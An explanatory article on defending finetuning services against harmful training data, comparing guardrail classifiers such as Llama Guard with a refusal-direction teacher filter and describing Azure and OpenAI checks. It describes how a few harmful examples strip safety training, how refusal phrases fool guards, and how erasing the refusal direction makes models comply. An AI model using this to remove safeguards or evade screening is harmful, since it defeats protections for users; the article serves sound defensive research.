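# Filtering harmful prompts out of finetuning data: guardrail classifiers and model-guided filters compared

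## Why filter a user's data before finetuning?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including instructions for making a weapon. Developers therefore add safety training. In its simplest form, they give the model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it declines the harmful requests and answers the rest. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training favours the ones they preferred.

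Finetuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to one task, such as summarising medical papers. Several companies sell this as a service in which the customer uploads examples and the company does the training. Safety training can wear off during finetuning, and does so fastest when the uploaded examples are harmful. Researchers use the term "harmful finetuning" whether or not the customer meant any harm.

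One defence is to remove dangerous examples from the customer's data before training starts. A provider can do this with a guardrail classifier, a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe according to a written list of harms. It can instead use a model-guided filter, which scores each example using a reference model's activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) or its gradients (the direction in which training on the example would move the weights).

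### What happens to an uploaded dataset

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer finetunes a model by writing a file of at least ten example conversations, uploading it, picking a base model and starting a job. OpenAI trains the model and keeps the weights on its own servers, where the customer can send it requests. OpenAI closed job creation to new customers in May 2026 and will close it to its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Other companies still offer finetuning. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains how to finetune Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Microsoft (2026) published a similar guide for GPT-4.1.

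Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the training step as follows. Each example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Starting from weights θ, the provider looks for the change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Training makes the uploaded answers more probable, and nothing in the formula depends on whether an answer is good. If the customer pairs a request for malware with working malware, training raises the probability of that answer just as it would for a medical summary, which makes a refusal less probable.

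The damage can also spread to requests that were not in the data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked into why in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, using Llama2-7B, a small open model that they had safety-trained themselves. They finetuned it on a sentiment-classification task mixed with harmful question-and-answer pairs. The larger the harmful share, the lower the probability the model gave to the refusals from its safety training. When they trained it on harmful pairs alone, it also gave higher probability to harmful answers on questions it had never seen. So the model was learning to comply, not just memorising particular answers.

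Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, interpret this as removing a guardrail rather than adding a new skill. That seems right, because ten examples can be enough, and ten examples cannot teach a model to write malware, so the ability must have been there already. In 2023 Qi and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service for under $0.20. They tested it on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% before finetuning to 88.8% after. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a safety-trained open model, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

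This was a worst case in one respect, since the uploaded datasets contained only harmful examples. The result may not carry over to a dataset with ten harmful examples among a thousand good ones. The basic weakness has persisted since 2023, however. Microsoft (2026) still described safety-trained models as easy to unalign by finetuning after release.

### Where a provider can act

In the usual threat model, the customer controls the finetuning data and the provider controls everything else. The provider can therefore act at four points.

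A provider can act before any customer data arrives, by cleaning the pretraining text or making the safety training more robust, and it only has to do this once. But more ordinary safety training only limits the damage. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave an open model, Llama3-8B, either 1,000 or 10,000 examples of safety training, then finetuned it on user data that was 10% harmful. The model with 1,000 safety examples went on to answer 48.1% of harmful test prompts harmfully, compared with 16.2% for the model with 10,000. When half the user data was harmful, those rates rose to 79.8% and 71.3%.

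A finetuning provider can act before, during or after training. Filtering acts on the data. Huang and colleagues class it as a finetuning-stage defence, but it can run before training begins and need not change the training procedure. During finetuning, the provider can, for instance, mix in safety examples or limit how far the weights may move. Afterwards, it can test the finished model or repair its weights. OpenAI tests each finetuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Huang and colleagues point out that repeating the safety training after every job is unattractive because of the computing it requires and because it may undo some of what the customer paid for.

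Filtering acts on the finetuning data, which is the only thing an attacker controls. It also helps customers who have collected harmful text by accident and have no way to find it, which Huang and colleagues think is more common than a deliberate attack. A provider can combine filtering with any of the other defences.

One drawback of filtering is that a person or program must read the customer's data, which raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, as Qi and colleagues note. Filtering also protects only models that stay on the provider's servers, since anyone who downloads open weights can train them on any data. Some data that looks harmless weakens safety too. Even when the data is plainly harmful, the filter has to be good enough to detect it. None of the harmful examples used by Qi and colleagues triggered OpenAI's screening at the time, yet GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness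 rating to all 100 examples in their largest attack when asked to rate them.

### The usual experiment

Most research on these defences follows the same design. Researchers build a user dataset in which a fraction p, the harmful ratio, consists of harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the rest comes from an ordinary task. They finetune a model on the mixture, with or without a defence, then measure how often it gives harmful answers to harmful test prompts and how well it does the task.

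In the version of Ham and colleagues, the dataset has 1,000 examples and the ordinary task is usually GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A judge model reads 1,000 answers to harmful test prompts, and the percentage it labels harmful is the harmful score. Finetuning accuracy is the share of mathematics problems solved. With no defence beyond the initial safety training, the results were these:

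| Harmful ratio p | Harmful score | Finetuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 41.1 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 39.9 |
| 0.3 | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| 0.5 | 71.3 | 37.1 |

Accuracy hardly moves while safety collapses, so a customer who checks only the task would notice very little.

When Ham and colleagues held the harmful ratio p at 0.1 but enlarged the dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, the harmful score still rose from 16.2 to 63.2. The larger dataset contained 250 harmful examples, and its score was close to the 57.3 that 300 harmful examples produced in a dataset of 1,000. The number of harmful examples seems to matter at least as much as their share, which is a problem for filters because one that misses a fixed percentage lets more of them through as datasets grow.

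*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), one of two datasets that recur throughout this literature, supplies the harmful material. Its creators took questions that people had written to provoke bad answers, had a language model answer each several times, and paid crowdworkers to label each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. The larger release has 16,851 distinct prompts and 333,963 labelled pairs, about 55% of them unsafe. Many of the pairs are repeats, because several people labelled the same pair. The crowdworkers agreed on safe or unsafe about 82% of the time, so some of a filter's apparent errors will be cases on which people also disagree.

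The harmless data comes from Alpaca, which pairs everyday instructions with helpful answers. Ham and colleagues, for example, assume that the provider already has 5,000 BeaverTails prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 Alpaca prompts with their normal answers, and can use them to build its defence.

Ham and colleagues use BeaverTails for the provider's safety data, the harmful examples in the user's data and the test prompts. Using one dataset is convenient, but it makes the defender's task somewhat easier, because the three subsets share a style and a list of harms even though they do not overlap. A real provider cannot be sure that its customers' uploads will resemble its safety data.

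### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can err in two ways, by keeping a harmful example or by removing a harmless one. Huang and colleagues measured both for a moderation model released with BeaverTails. It let through 7.71% of harmful examples and removed 3.64% of harmless ones. Applied to a dataset of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, those rates give, in round numbers:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
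|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless | 33 | 867 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table.

- Recall is the share of harmful examples that the filter removes: 92 of 100, or 92%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it removes by mistake: 33 of 900, or just under 4%.
- Precision is the share of removed examples that really were harmful: 92 of 125, or 74%.
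- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 82%. It is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Plain accuracy, the share of all examples that the filter handles correctly, is 96% here, but even a filter that removed nothing would score 90%.

Precision and F1 also depend on how much harmful data the dataset contains. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 examples are harmful. The same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, now removes about 9 harmful examples and 36 harmless ones. Precision falls to 20% and F1 to 33%, whereas F1 would be 94% on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless examples. F1 on a balanced benchmark therefore poorly predicts how the filter will perform for a customer whose data is nearly all harmless. The false positive rate is a better guide to how much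 harmless data that customer will lose.

### Judging the prompt or the pair

A training example has a prompt and an answer, and a filter may read the prompt alone or both together. Ji and colleagues argue for judging the pair. A question about how to make methamphetamine is dangerous when a recipe follows it, but a good answer to the same question can neutralise the risk. In their data, about 45% of the question-answer pairs were labelled safe, even though the questions were written to provoke harmful answers. A filter that reads only the prompt has to treat every answer to a question alike, so it must either keep the bad answers or throw out the good ones.

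A filter can discard valuable data, such as harmful prompts paired with refusals, which are what safety training uses. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such pairs to the 100 harmful examples they used to finetune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers given the worst rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Losing the refusals matters less if the filter has caught every harmful example, but it still matters to a customer who wants the model to learn when and how to decline, such as one building a homework helper for teenagers.

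Microsoft checks training data uploaded to its Azure service and fails the whole job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, whereas researchers usually drop the harmful examples and train on the rest. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer complained that a job had failed because of 70 instances of violent content. The customer was building a classifier and said it needed those examples. The task was probably to label violent text, in which case the violence was in the input and the desired output was only a label.

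The usual experiment cannot detect this kind of loss. Ham and colleagues pair every harmful prompt in the user's data with a harmful answer, so checking only the prompts does not hurt a filter's results.

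## How does a guardrail classifier judge uploaded training data?

Most guardrail classifiers are language models finetuned to read a conversation and write a verdict on it. Meta introduced the approach in December 2023 with Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which it built from Llama2-7b, a model with seven billion weights. Meta designed it to check live chats, labelling both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers. An uploaded training example also consists of a user's message and an answer, so a provider can run the same check on each example before training.

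### One example, step by step

Inan and colleagues illustrate the format with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Suppose a customer has uploaded that exchange as a training example. The provider inserts it into an instruction with four parts:

1. the task, which is to judge either the user's message or the answer
2. a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of each
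3. the conversation itself
4. the output format: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories on the second

The provider runs Llama Guard once on the question and once on the answer. It outputs "safe" for the question, and "unsafe" followed by the number for criminal planning for the answer. The provider therefore removes this example, which it would have kept if it had screened only prompts.

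The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Some of the descriptions are stricter than the category names suggest. For example, if a person expresses an intent to self-harm, any answer that does not link to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is supportive. A charity that uploaded its counsellors' replies could therefore have many supportive ones filtered out.

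A one-word verdict does not tell the provider how close the call was, but the probabilities behind it do. Llama Guard's first output is a single token (a piece of text that the model handles as a unit), either "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" can therefore serve as a score:

s = p("unsafe" | instruction, categories, conversation)

The provider chooses a threshold τ and removes every example with s ≥ τ. Picking the more probable word is equivalent to setting τ = 0.5, as long as the model gives almost no probability to other words. At that threshold, an example that scores 0.3 stays in the dataset. A provider more worried about missing harmful examples could set τ to 0.2, which would remove this example but also more of the harmless examples.

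Other guards turn probabilities into verdicts in slightly different ways. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on attacks and guards, compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for Google's ShieldGemma. One rule in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses a series of scores for each answer and flags the answer if any score reaches 0.91 or three in a row each reach 0.86.

A provider can also put one category in the instruction and run the guard once per category. This takes more compute, but it gives a separate score for each category, so the provider can be stricter about weapons than about sexual content.

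Training files do not fit Llama Guard's chat format perfectly. Its instruction takes user and agent turns, but an uploaded example may also have a system prompt, so the provider has to decide where to put it. Long conversations may also be a problem because Meta built the model's training set from single exchanges, even though the format allows several turns.

### How Meta trained it

Inan and colleagues started with conversations that Anthropic had released for research on harmlessness. They kept only the first user message of each and had one of Meta's models write new answers, some complying and some refusing. Meta's red team, whose usual job is to provoke bad behaviour from models, then labelled each message and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing.

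The categories are very uneven in size. The red team put 3,915 user messages under criminal planning, but only 166 under weapons and 89 under suicide and self-harm. A quarter of the data was held back from training, so Llama Guard learned the self-harm category from fewer than about 70 user messages and a similar number of answers.

The training was ordinary finetuning, with the instruction as the prompt and the correct verdict as the target answer. It took 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

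Meta also altered some of the training examples so that the model would follow whatever list of categories it was given, rather than memorise one list. In some examples, the researchers deleted categories that the conversation did not violate and left the verdict unchanged. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the verdict to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering of the categories.

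Llama Guard's instruction contains its list of harm categories, so a provider can rewrite the list with little effort and no retraining. Inan and colleagues tried this on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard's score rose slightly, from 0.837 with Meta's categories to 0.847 with OpenAI's, and reached 0.872 when the instruction also contained two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856.

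### Later versions and other guards

Meta now uses a longer list. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, version 3 uses hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Mozilla.ai's guide to the model, *Llama Guard*, lists 14 categories and eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. The first version was finetuned only on English data. The new list names harms that the old one did not, such as defamation, privacy violations and false information about elections. Its last category, code interpreter abuse, covers attempts to misuse an AI system's tool for running programs.

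Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025. Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). It has 12 billion weights and can judge prompts with several images, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Support for a user's own categories may have weakened in later versions of Llama Guard. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that tabulates guards, does not count versions 2 to 4 among those that accept such categories.

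These are some of the guards that researchers were still using in 2026:

| Guard | First release | Weights (billions) | Training examples | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 | about 10,500 | Categories in the instruction |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 | 86,759 | Also labels refusals |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 2 or 9 | – | Score from "Yes" and "No" |
| GuardReasoner | 2025 | 1, 3 or 8 | 127,544 | Reasons before the verdict |
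| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 | not disclosed | Text and images |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 1.19 million | A third label, "controversial" |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 | not disclosed | User's own policy, with explanations |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 | 2.80 million | Verdict first, then an explanation |

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. A provider can use the refusal label to keep finetuning examples that pair a harmful prompt with a refusal.

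Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a "controversial" label for borderline content. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts this content as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. Choosing between the modes works like choosing between two thresholds.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy that the user supplies. Other developers have built guards for the same purpose, including PolicyGuard and DynaGuard. *UniGuard* (2026) groups these two separately from general content guards such as Llama Guard 3. Such policy-based guards suit a finetuning provider whose terms of use forbid things that aren't on any standard list.

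Given a suitable prompt, general models such as GPT-5.4 can also classify text. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested general models alongside the dedicated guards Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) differs more in how it works, because it writes out its reasoning before its verdict. To train it, the researchers took four existing datasets and gave GPT-4o each example with its correct label. GPT-4o wrote an average of 3.6 reasoning steps leading to that label, and the researchers finetuned a model on the results.

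They followed this with a second round of training on hard cases. For each example they drew several outputs from the model and looked for examples on which some verdicts were right and others wrong. They then trained the model to prefer the right outputs, giving each example the weight

α = 1 + Norm(k_incorrect − k_correct, γ)

Here the two k's are the numbers of wrong and right outputs. Norm scales their difference to between −γ and γ, where γ is less than 1. Examples that the model usually got wrong therefore count for more.

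A guard takes longer to write several sentences than one word. This delay matters much less before a training job, which can take hours anyway, than in a live chat, where a user is waiting. A finetuning provider can therefore use a slower guard than a chatbot company can.

### Tuning a guard on new data

A provider can use a guard as released (a zero-shot guard) or train it further on data like the data it will screen (a tuned guard). Tuning requires conversations with correct labels. The provider inserts each conversation into the guard's usual instruction and trains the guard to output the correct verdict.

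Inan and colleagues used ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 labelled examples from real conversations with AI systems, to test how much data Llama Guard needs to learn a new policy. They trained both Llama Guard and the plain Llama2-7b on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training portion. Before any tuning, Llama2-7b could not do the task because its output was malformed. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match what Llama2-7b achieved with all of it, so learning one policy evidently makes it easier to learn another. That 20% would be about a thousand examples, since the training portion has 5,082 in the copy of ToxicChat that Liu and colleagues used.

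Most providers could obtain a thousand labelled examples. In Ham and colleagues' experiments, the provider's safety data is ten times that size, but it pairs harmful prompts only with refusals, which are safe answers. The provider could use this data to train a guard to recognize harmful prompts, but it would need harmful answers from another source to train the guard to recognize those too.

Tuning also makes research results harder to interpret. If all the harmful training examples come from BeaverTails and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, a guard can do well by learning to tell the two datasets apart. Its score would then overstate how well it works for a customer whose harmful examples look different. Even a guard used as released may score too high if it was trained on data from the same source as the test. GuardReasoner's training data includes 27,186 examples from BeaverTails, which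 many experiments use for their harmful user data.

### What a guard misses

The most obvious gap is any harm that is not on the list. The first Llama Guard has no category for defamation or privacy, so an example that teaches a model to expose people's home addresses may pass. This is partly deliberate, because Meta trained the model to ignore harms that the instruction does not mention by deleting the violated categories from an instruction and changing the verdict to "safe". A longer list helps, but it covers only the harms that someone has anticipated.

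Even with a perfect list, a guard would judge only what a text contains, while a provider cares about how training on it changes the model. Llama Guard's score for an example does not depend on which model the customer is finetuning or on what else is in the file, so a harmful example gets the same score whether it is the only one or one of hundreds.

An example's effect on the model also depends on the training method. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that customers can mark an answer in a conversation so that training skips it. A bad answer marked this way is only context for a later, better one, but a guard that judges the whole conversation may still flag it. Microsoft also offers direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely than the other. If the rejected answer is harmful, the example probably makes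 the model safer, but a guard that checks both answers would remove it. Conversely, an example can look harmless and still weaken safety training, in which case the guard won't flag it.

Guards also make mistakes about plainly harmful text. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited nine guards from six families and found that many treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. The researchers added a short refusal phrase to harmful answers that a guard had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful content in place. In a substantial minority of cases, the guard changed its verdict to harmless. Adding an unrelated sentence usually had much less effect.

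The likely cause is the training data. Developers often collect safe answers from models that refuse harmful requests and unsafe answers from models that comply. In WildGuard's training data, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, all labeled harmless. A guard can't learn from these examples that an answer can contain a refusal and still be harmful. WildGuard was among the worst affected, while two guards trained on a wider variety of safe answers were much less affected, which supports this explanation. Smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones from the same family. GuardReasoner also had the problem, so writing out reasons does not eliminate it.

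Feng and colleagues reduced the error without retraining the guards. They found and suppressed a small set of components inside each guard that carried the association. Across seven guards, this lowered the average failure rate on one test set from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

A guardrail classifier's tendency to rate refusals as safe is partly useful to a finetuning provider, since most uploaded refusals really are safe and worth keeping. But the classifier may also pass a harmful answer that contains a refusal. The usual experiment is unlikely to measure this risk, because most of its harmful examples contain no refusal.

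### What Azure and OpenAI check

Microsoft and OpenAI both screen the uploaded data and then test the finished model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the procedure on Azure for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. The data check covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. When a job fails, the customer receives a message naming the categories. After training, Azure holds a simulated conversation with the new model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Customers do not pay for training if the data or the model fails its check.

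The thresholds for testing the finished model are fixed. Microsoft lets some customers loosen the content filters on their deployed models, but this doesn't affect the finetuning checks. Ayala, whose finetuning job failed because of violent content, already had permission to change the deployment filters and asked whether that permission could extend to training data.

Instructions for fraud or for making drugs do not clearly belong in any of the four categories, and the test of the finished model has the same gap. Azure's actual checks may be broader than the official description. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a third-party copy of what appears to be a Microsoft instruction file for coding assistants, warns that Azure may also reject prompts that ask a model to reveal its reasoning. This is weak evidence, and it concerns data for reinforcement learning.

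Azure's finetuning service is still open. Microsoft's finetuning guide lists the GPT-4.1 family and open models such as Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, and Microsoft (2026) was extending training to more regions in April. The safety guide names only GPT-4 models, so it is unclear whether the open models go through the same checks. Access to older models is narrowing. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could train those two models until at least the end of September 2026. GPT-4.1 training continues until Microsoft retires the base model.

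OpenAI's rules for uploaded files are less clear, because its finetuning guide describes only the test after training. Customers know about the file check mostly from an error message that several of them have posted on OpenAI's forum. According to the message, OpenAI blocked the file because it contained "too many examples" that violate its usage policies, or because it was an attempt to create model outputs that do. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some violations, but the message doesn't include a number.

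If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and then tests it against the usage policies. A customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows this order. If the model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which of its 13 categories the model failed.

OpenAI is closing its finetuning service in stages. In July 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days. Finetuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on 14 January 2027, about a week after training ends for everyone.

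### When the public tool and the private check disagree

OpenAI also offers a free moderation model that customers can run on their data before uploading it. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. In OpenAI's own tests on text, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.95 for sexual content to 0.64 for threatening harassment. It was 0.75 for advice on illegal acts, probably the category closest to harmful finetuning data.

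Several customers report that their files passed OpenAI's moderation API but failed the finetuning check. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user ran the API on every example and it flagged almost nothing, yet OpenAI rejected the file. The user in *Fine-tuning blocked* had the same experience with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, although OpenAI accepted the same dataset for GPT-3.5. On Azure, Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described a job that failed for violence even though the moderation API had not flagged the data.

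The people who complained did not publish their data, so nobody else can tell whether their files were harmless. The private checks could plausibly differ from the moderation model, however. The moderation model and OpenAI's test of finished models each have 13 categories, but they share only nine. The test's other four cover policy-violating advice, propaganda and two kinds of sensitive data. If the file check uses a list similar to the test's, a file could easily pass one of the file check and the moderation model and fail the other.

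The checks may also change over time. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user retrained on an old dataset with the same settings, and the new model failed a test that the earlier one had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

### Removing rows or rejecting the job

A guard can work well in a system that deletes flagged rows, as most researchers do, but badly in one that rejects the whole finetuning job, as Azure and OpenAI do.

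Suppose that one flagged example is enough to fail a job. If a filter has a false positive rate f and makes its errors independently, a harmless file of n examples passes with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a single flagged example causes the whole file to be rejected, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% passes a harmless file of 1,000 examples only 37% of the time. At the 3.64% rate that Huang and colleagues measured for the BeaverTails moderation model, a harmless file of 100 examples passes only about 2.5% of the time. If the filter deleted only the flagged rows, the customer who uploaded the 100-example file would lose three or four examples and might not notice.

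A service that rejects whole jobs therefore has to be more lenient with individual examples. It can flag only severe content, as Azure does, or allow a certain number of violations, as OpenAI's error message suggests. Either way, some harmful examples get through. If a service tolerated violations in 1% of a file, a customer with 1,000 examples could include ten harmful ones. Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by finetuning it on only ten harmful examples, though ten might do less damage among 990 harmless ones.

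One advantage of rejection is that the customer finds out something is wrong and can correct it, whereas silent deletion may leave them with a model that wasn't trained on part of its task. If Azure had silently deleted the violent rows, Ayala's classifier would probably have trained without an error message and worked badly. Rejection also keeps a person involved in deciding what to cut. However, if a service names the failed category and doesn't charge for the attempt, it also gives malicious customers free feedback.

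When a job fails Azure's data check, the customer can remove individual rows and submit it again. SkillsMP's file describes a script that scores each row with Microsoft's public content-safety tool, identifies the rows that probably caused the failure and writes a new file without them.

The difference also limits how far research on filters applies to these two services. In many experiments, a tenth of the dataset is openly harmful. A service that rejects such a job produces no finetuned model, so there is no harmful score to measure. The published scores apply to a provider that deletes rows and trains on the rest.

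## How does a teacher model pick out harmful prompts?

A guardrail classifier learns to recognise harm from labelled text. A safety-trained chat model has already learned to refuse some requests and answer others, so its activations on harmful and harmless requests must differ before it starts its reply. Ham and colleagues built a filter on that difference. Their Ref-Teacher (first named ReFT) is a language model trained to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its activations on harmful and harmless prompts far apart. The provider runs it on every uploaded prompt and drops those whose activations resemble the activations on harmful prompts, without looking at the answers. The teacher then helps to train the customer's model.

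### The refusal feature

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that can carry information about all earlier tokens. The activation at the last token of a prompt can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer.

Ham and colleagues pick one layer and define the refusal feature R as a difference of means:

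R = mean of f(x) over harmful prompts − mean of f(x) over harmless prompts

Here f(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x. The subtraction cancels what harmful and harmless prompts have in common, and averaging smooths out the peculiarities of single prompts. If the model has had safety training, the result should include the difference between its activations before a refusal and before an answer.

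The definition comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that in 13 open chat models, adding R to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, and erasing the component along R made it comply with harmful requests. They therefore called R a refusal direction. To find it, they computed a candidate from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at every layer and at several token positions. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that best switched refusal on and off without changing much else. Ham and colleagues instead always use the last token and tune the layer.

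### The filter rule, with numbers

To compare a new prompt with R, Ham and colleagues use cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way regardless of their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The filter drops prompt x if

cos(R, f(x)) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the provider sets.

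Suppose that activations had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts have activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (3, 2). Two harmless ones have (−2, 1) and (0, −3), with mean (−1, −1). Then R = (3, 2) − (−1, −1) = (4, 3), which has length 5. Three new prompts arrive:

| Prompt | Activation | Similarity to R |
|---|---|---|
| How do I break into a parked car? | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | (0, 5) | 15/25 = 0.60 |
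| What is 15% of 80? | (−3, 4) | 0/25 = 0 |

With τ = 0.9, the filter drops only the question about the car. With τ = 0.5, it also drops the harmless question about the frozen program.

Unlike the activations in this example, real activations tend to have a large component that almost all prompts share. This component cancels out of R but stays in the activation of each new prompt, which brings the similarities closer together. If we add (30, −40) to every activation above, R is still (4, 3), but the three similarities become 0.10, 0.07 and 0. The filter can still separate the car question from the others, but only with a threshold of about 0.08. This may be why Ham and colleagues used a threshold of just 0.06 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama3-8B.

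### Training the teacher

Ham and colleagues assume that the provider has no safety-trained model to start from, so they build the teacher from a pretrained base model. They train it on 5,000 BeaverTails prompts with refusals and 5,000 Alpaca prompts with helpful answers, which they assume the provider already has. They train only LoRA weights, a small set of weights added to the model, and leave the original weights unchanged.

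For one harmless prompt x_s and one harmful prompt x_h, the loss is

ℓ(x_s, helpful answer) + ℓ(x_h, refusal) + λ · ( |1 + cos(f(x_s), R)| + |1 − cos(f(x_h), R)| )

The two ℓ terms make up the alignment loss. Each is the ordinary finetuning loss on the target answer, and together they teach the model when to refuse. The part multiplied by λ pushes the similarity to R towards −1 for harmless prompts and towards 1 for harmful ones. In the example above, the frozen-program question has a similarity of 0.60 instead of the target −1, so it adds 1.6λ to the loss. The car question adds only 0.04λ.

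The number λ sets how much the separation matters relative to the answers. Ham and colleagues warn that too large a value can distort the model's activations until its answers stop making sense.

R depends on the model's activations, which change throughout training, so Ham and colleagues keep recomputing it:

1. At the start there is no R. They set λ to 0, train on the alignment loss alone and collect the prompts that they use.
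2. After a fixed number of prompts, they compute R from the collected prompts and empty the collection.
3. They switch on the separation loss and continue training with this R.
4. Each time they have used the same number of prompts again, they recompute R.

This means the provider doesn't need a separate round of safety training to obtain R. It also makes the process partly circular, because the separation loss moves activations along R, and the next R is the difference between those moved activations. This isn't a drawback for a classifier, since the gap keeps widening. But it means that R in the finished teacher differs in kind from the direction that Arditi and colleagues studied. They found their direction in chat models that nobody had trained to have one, whereas Ham and colleagues use labelled examples to shape R directly.

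### How much the training improves separation

Ham and colleagues tested the filter rule on 500 BeaverTails and 500 Alpaca prompts that they had kept out of the teacher's training. They compared the base model, the developer's instruction-tuned version and their own teacher, with a separate threshold for each:

| Model | Threshold τ | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
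| Llama3-8B, base | 0.34 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.06 | 95.2 | 6.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama3-8B, teacher | 0.97 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, base | −0.037 | 87.8 | 38.8 | 74.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.035 | 90.4 | 29.6 | 80.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, teacher | 0.97 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 0.15 | 97.6 | 11.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 93.2 | 2.8 | 95.2 |
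| Qwen2-7B, teacher | 0.90 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 99.7 |

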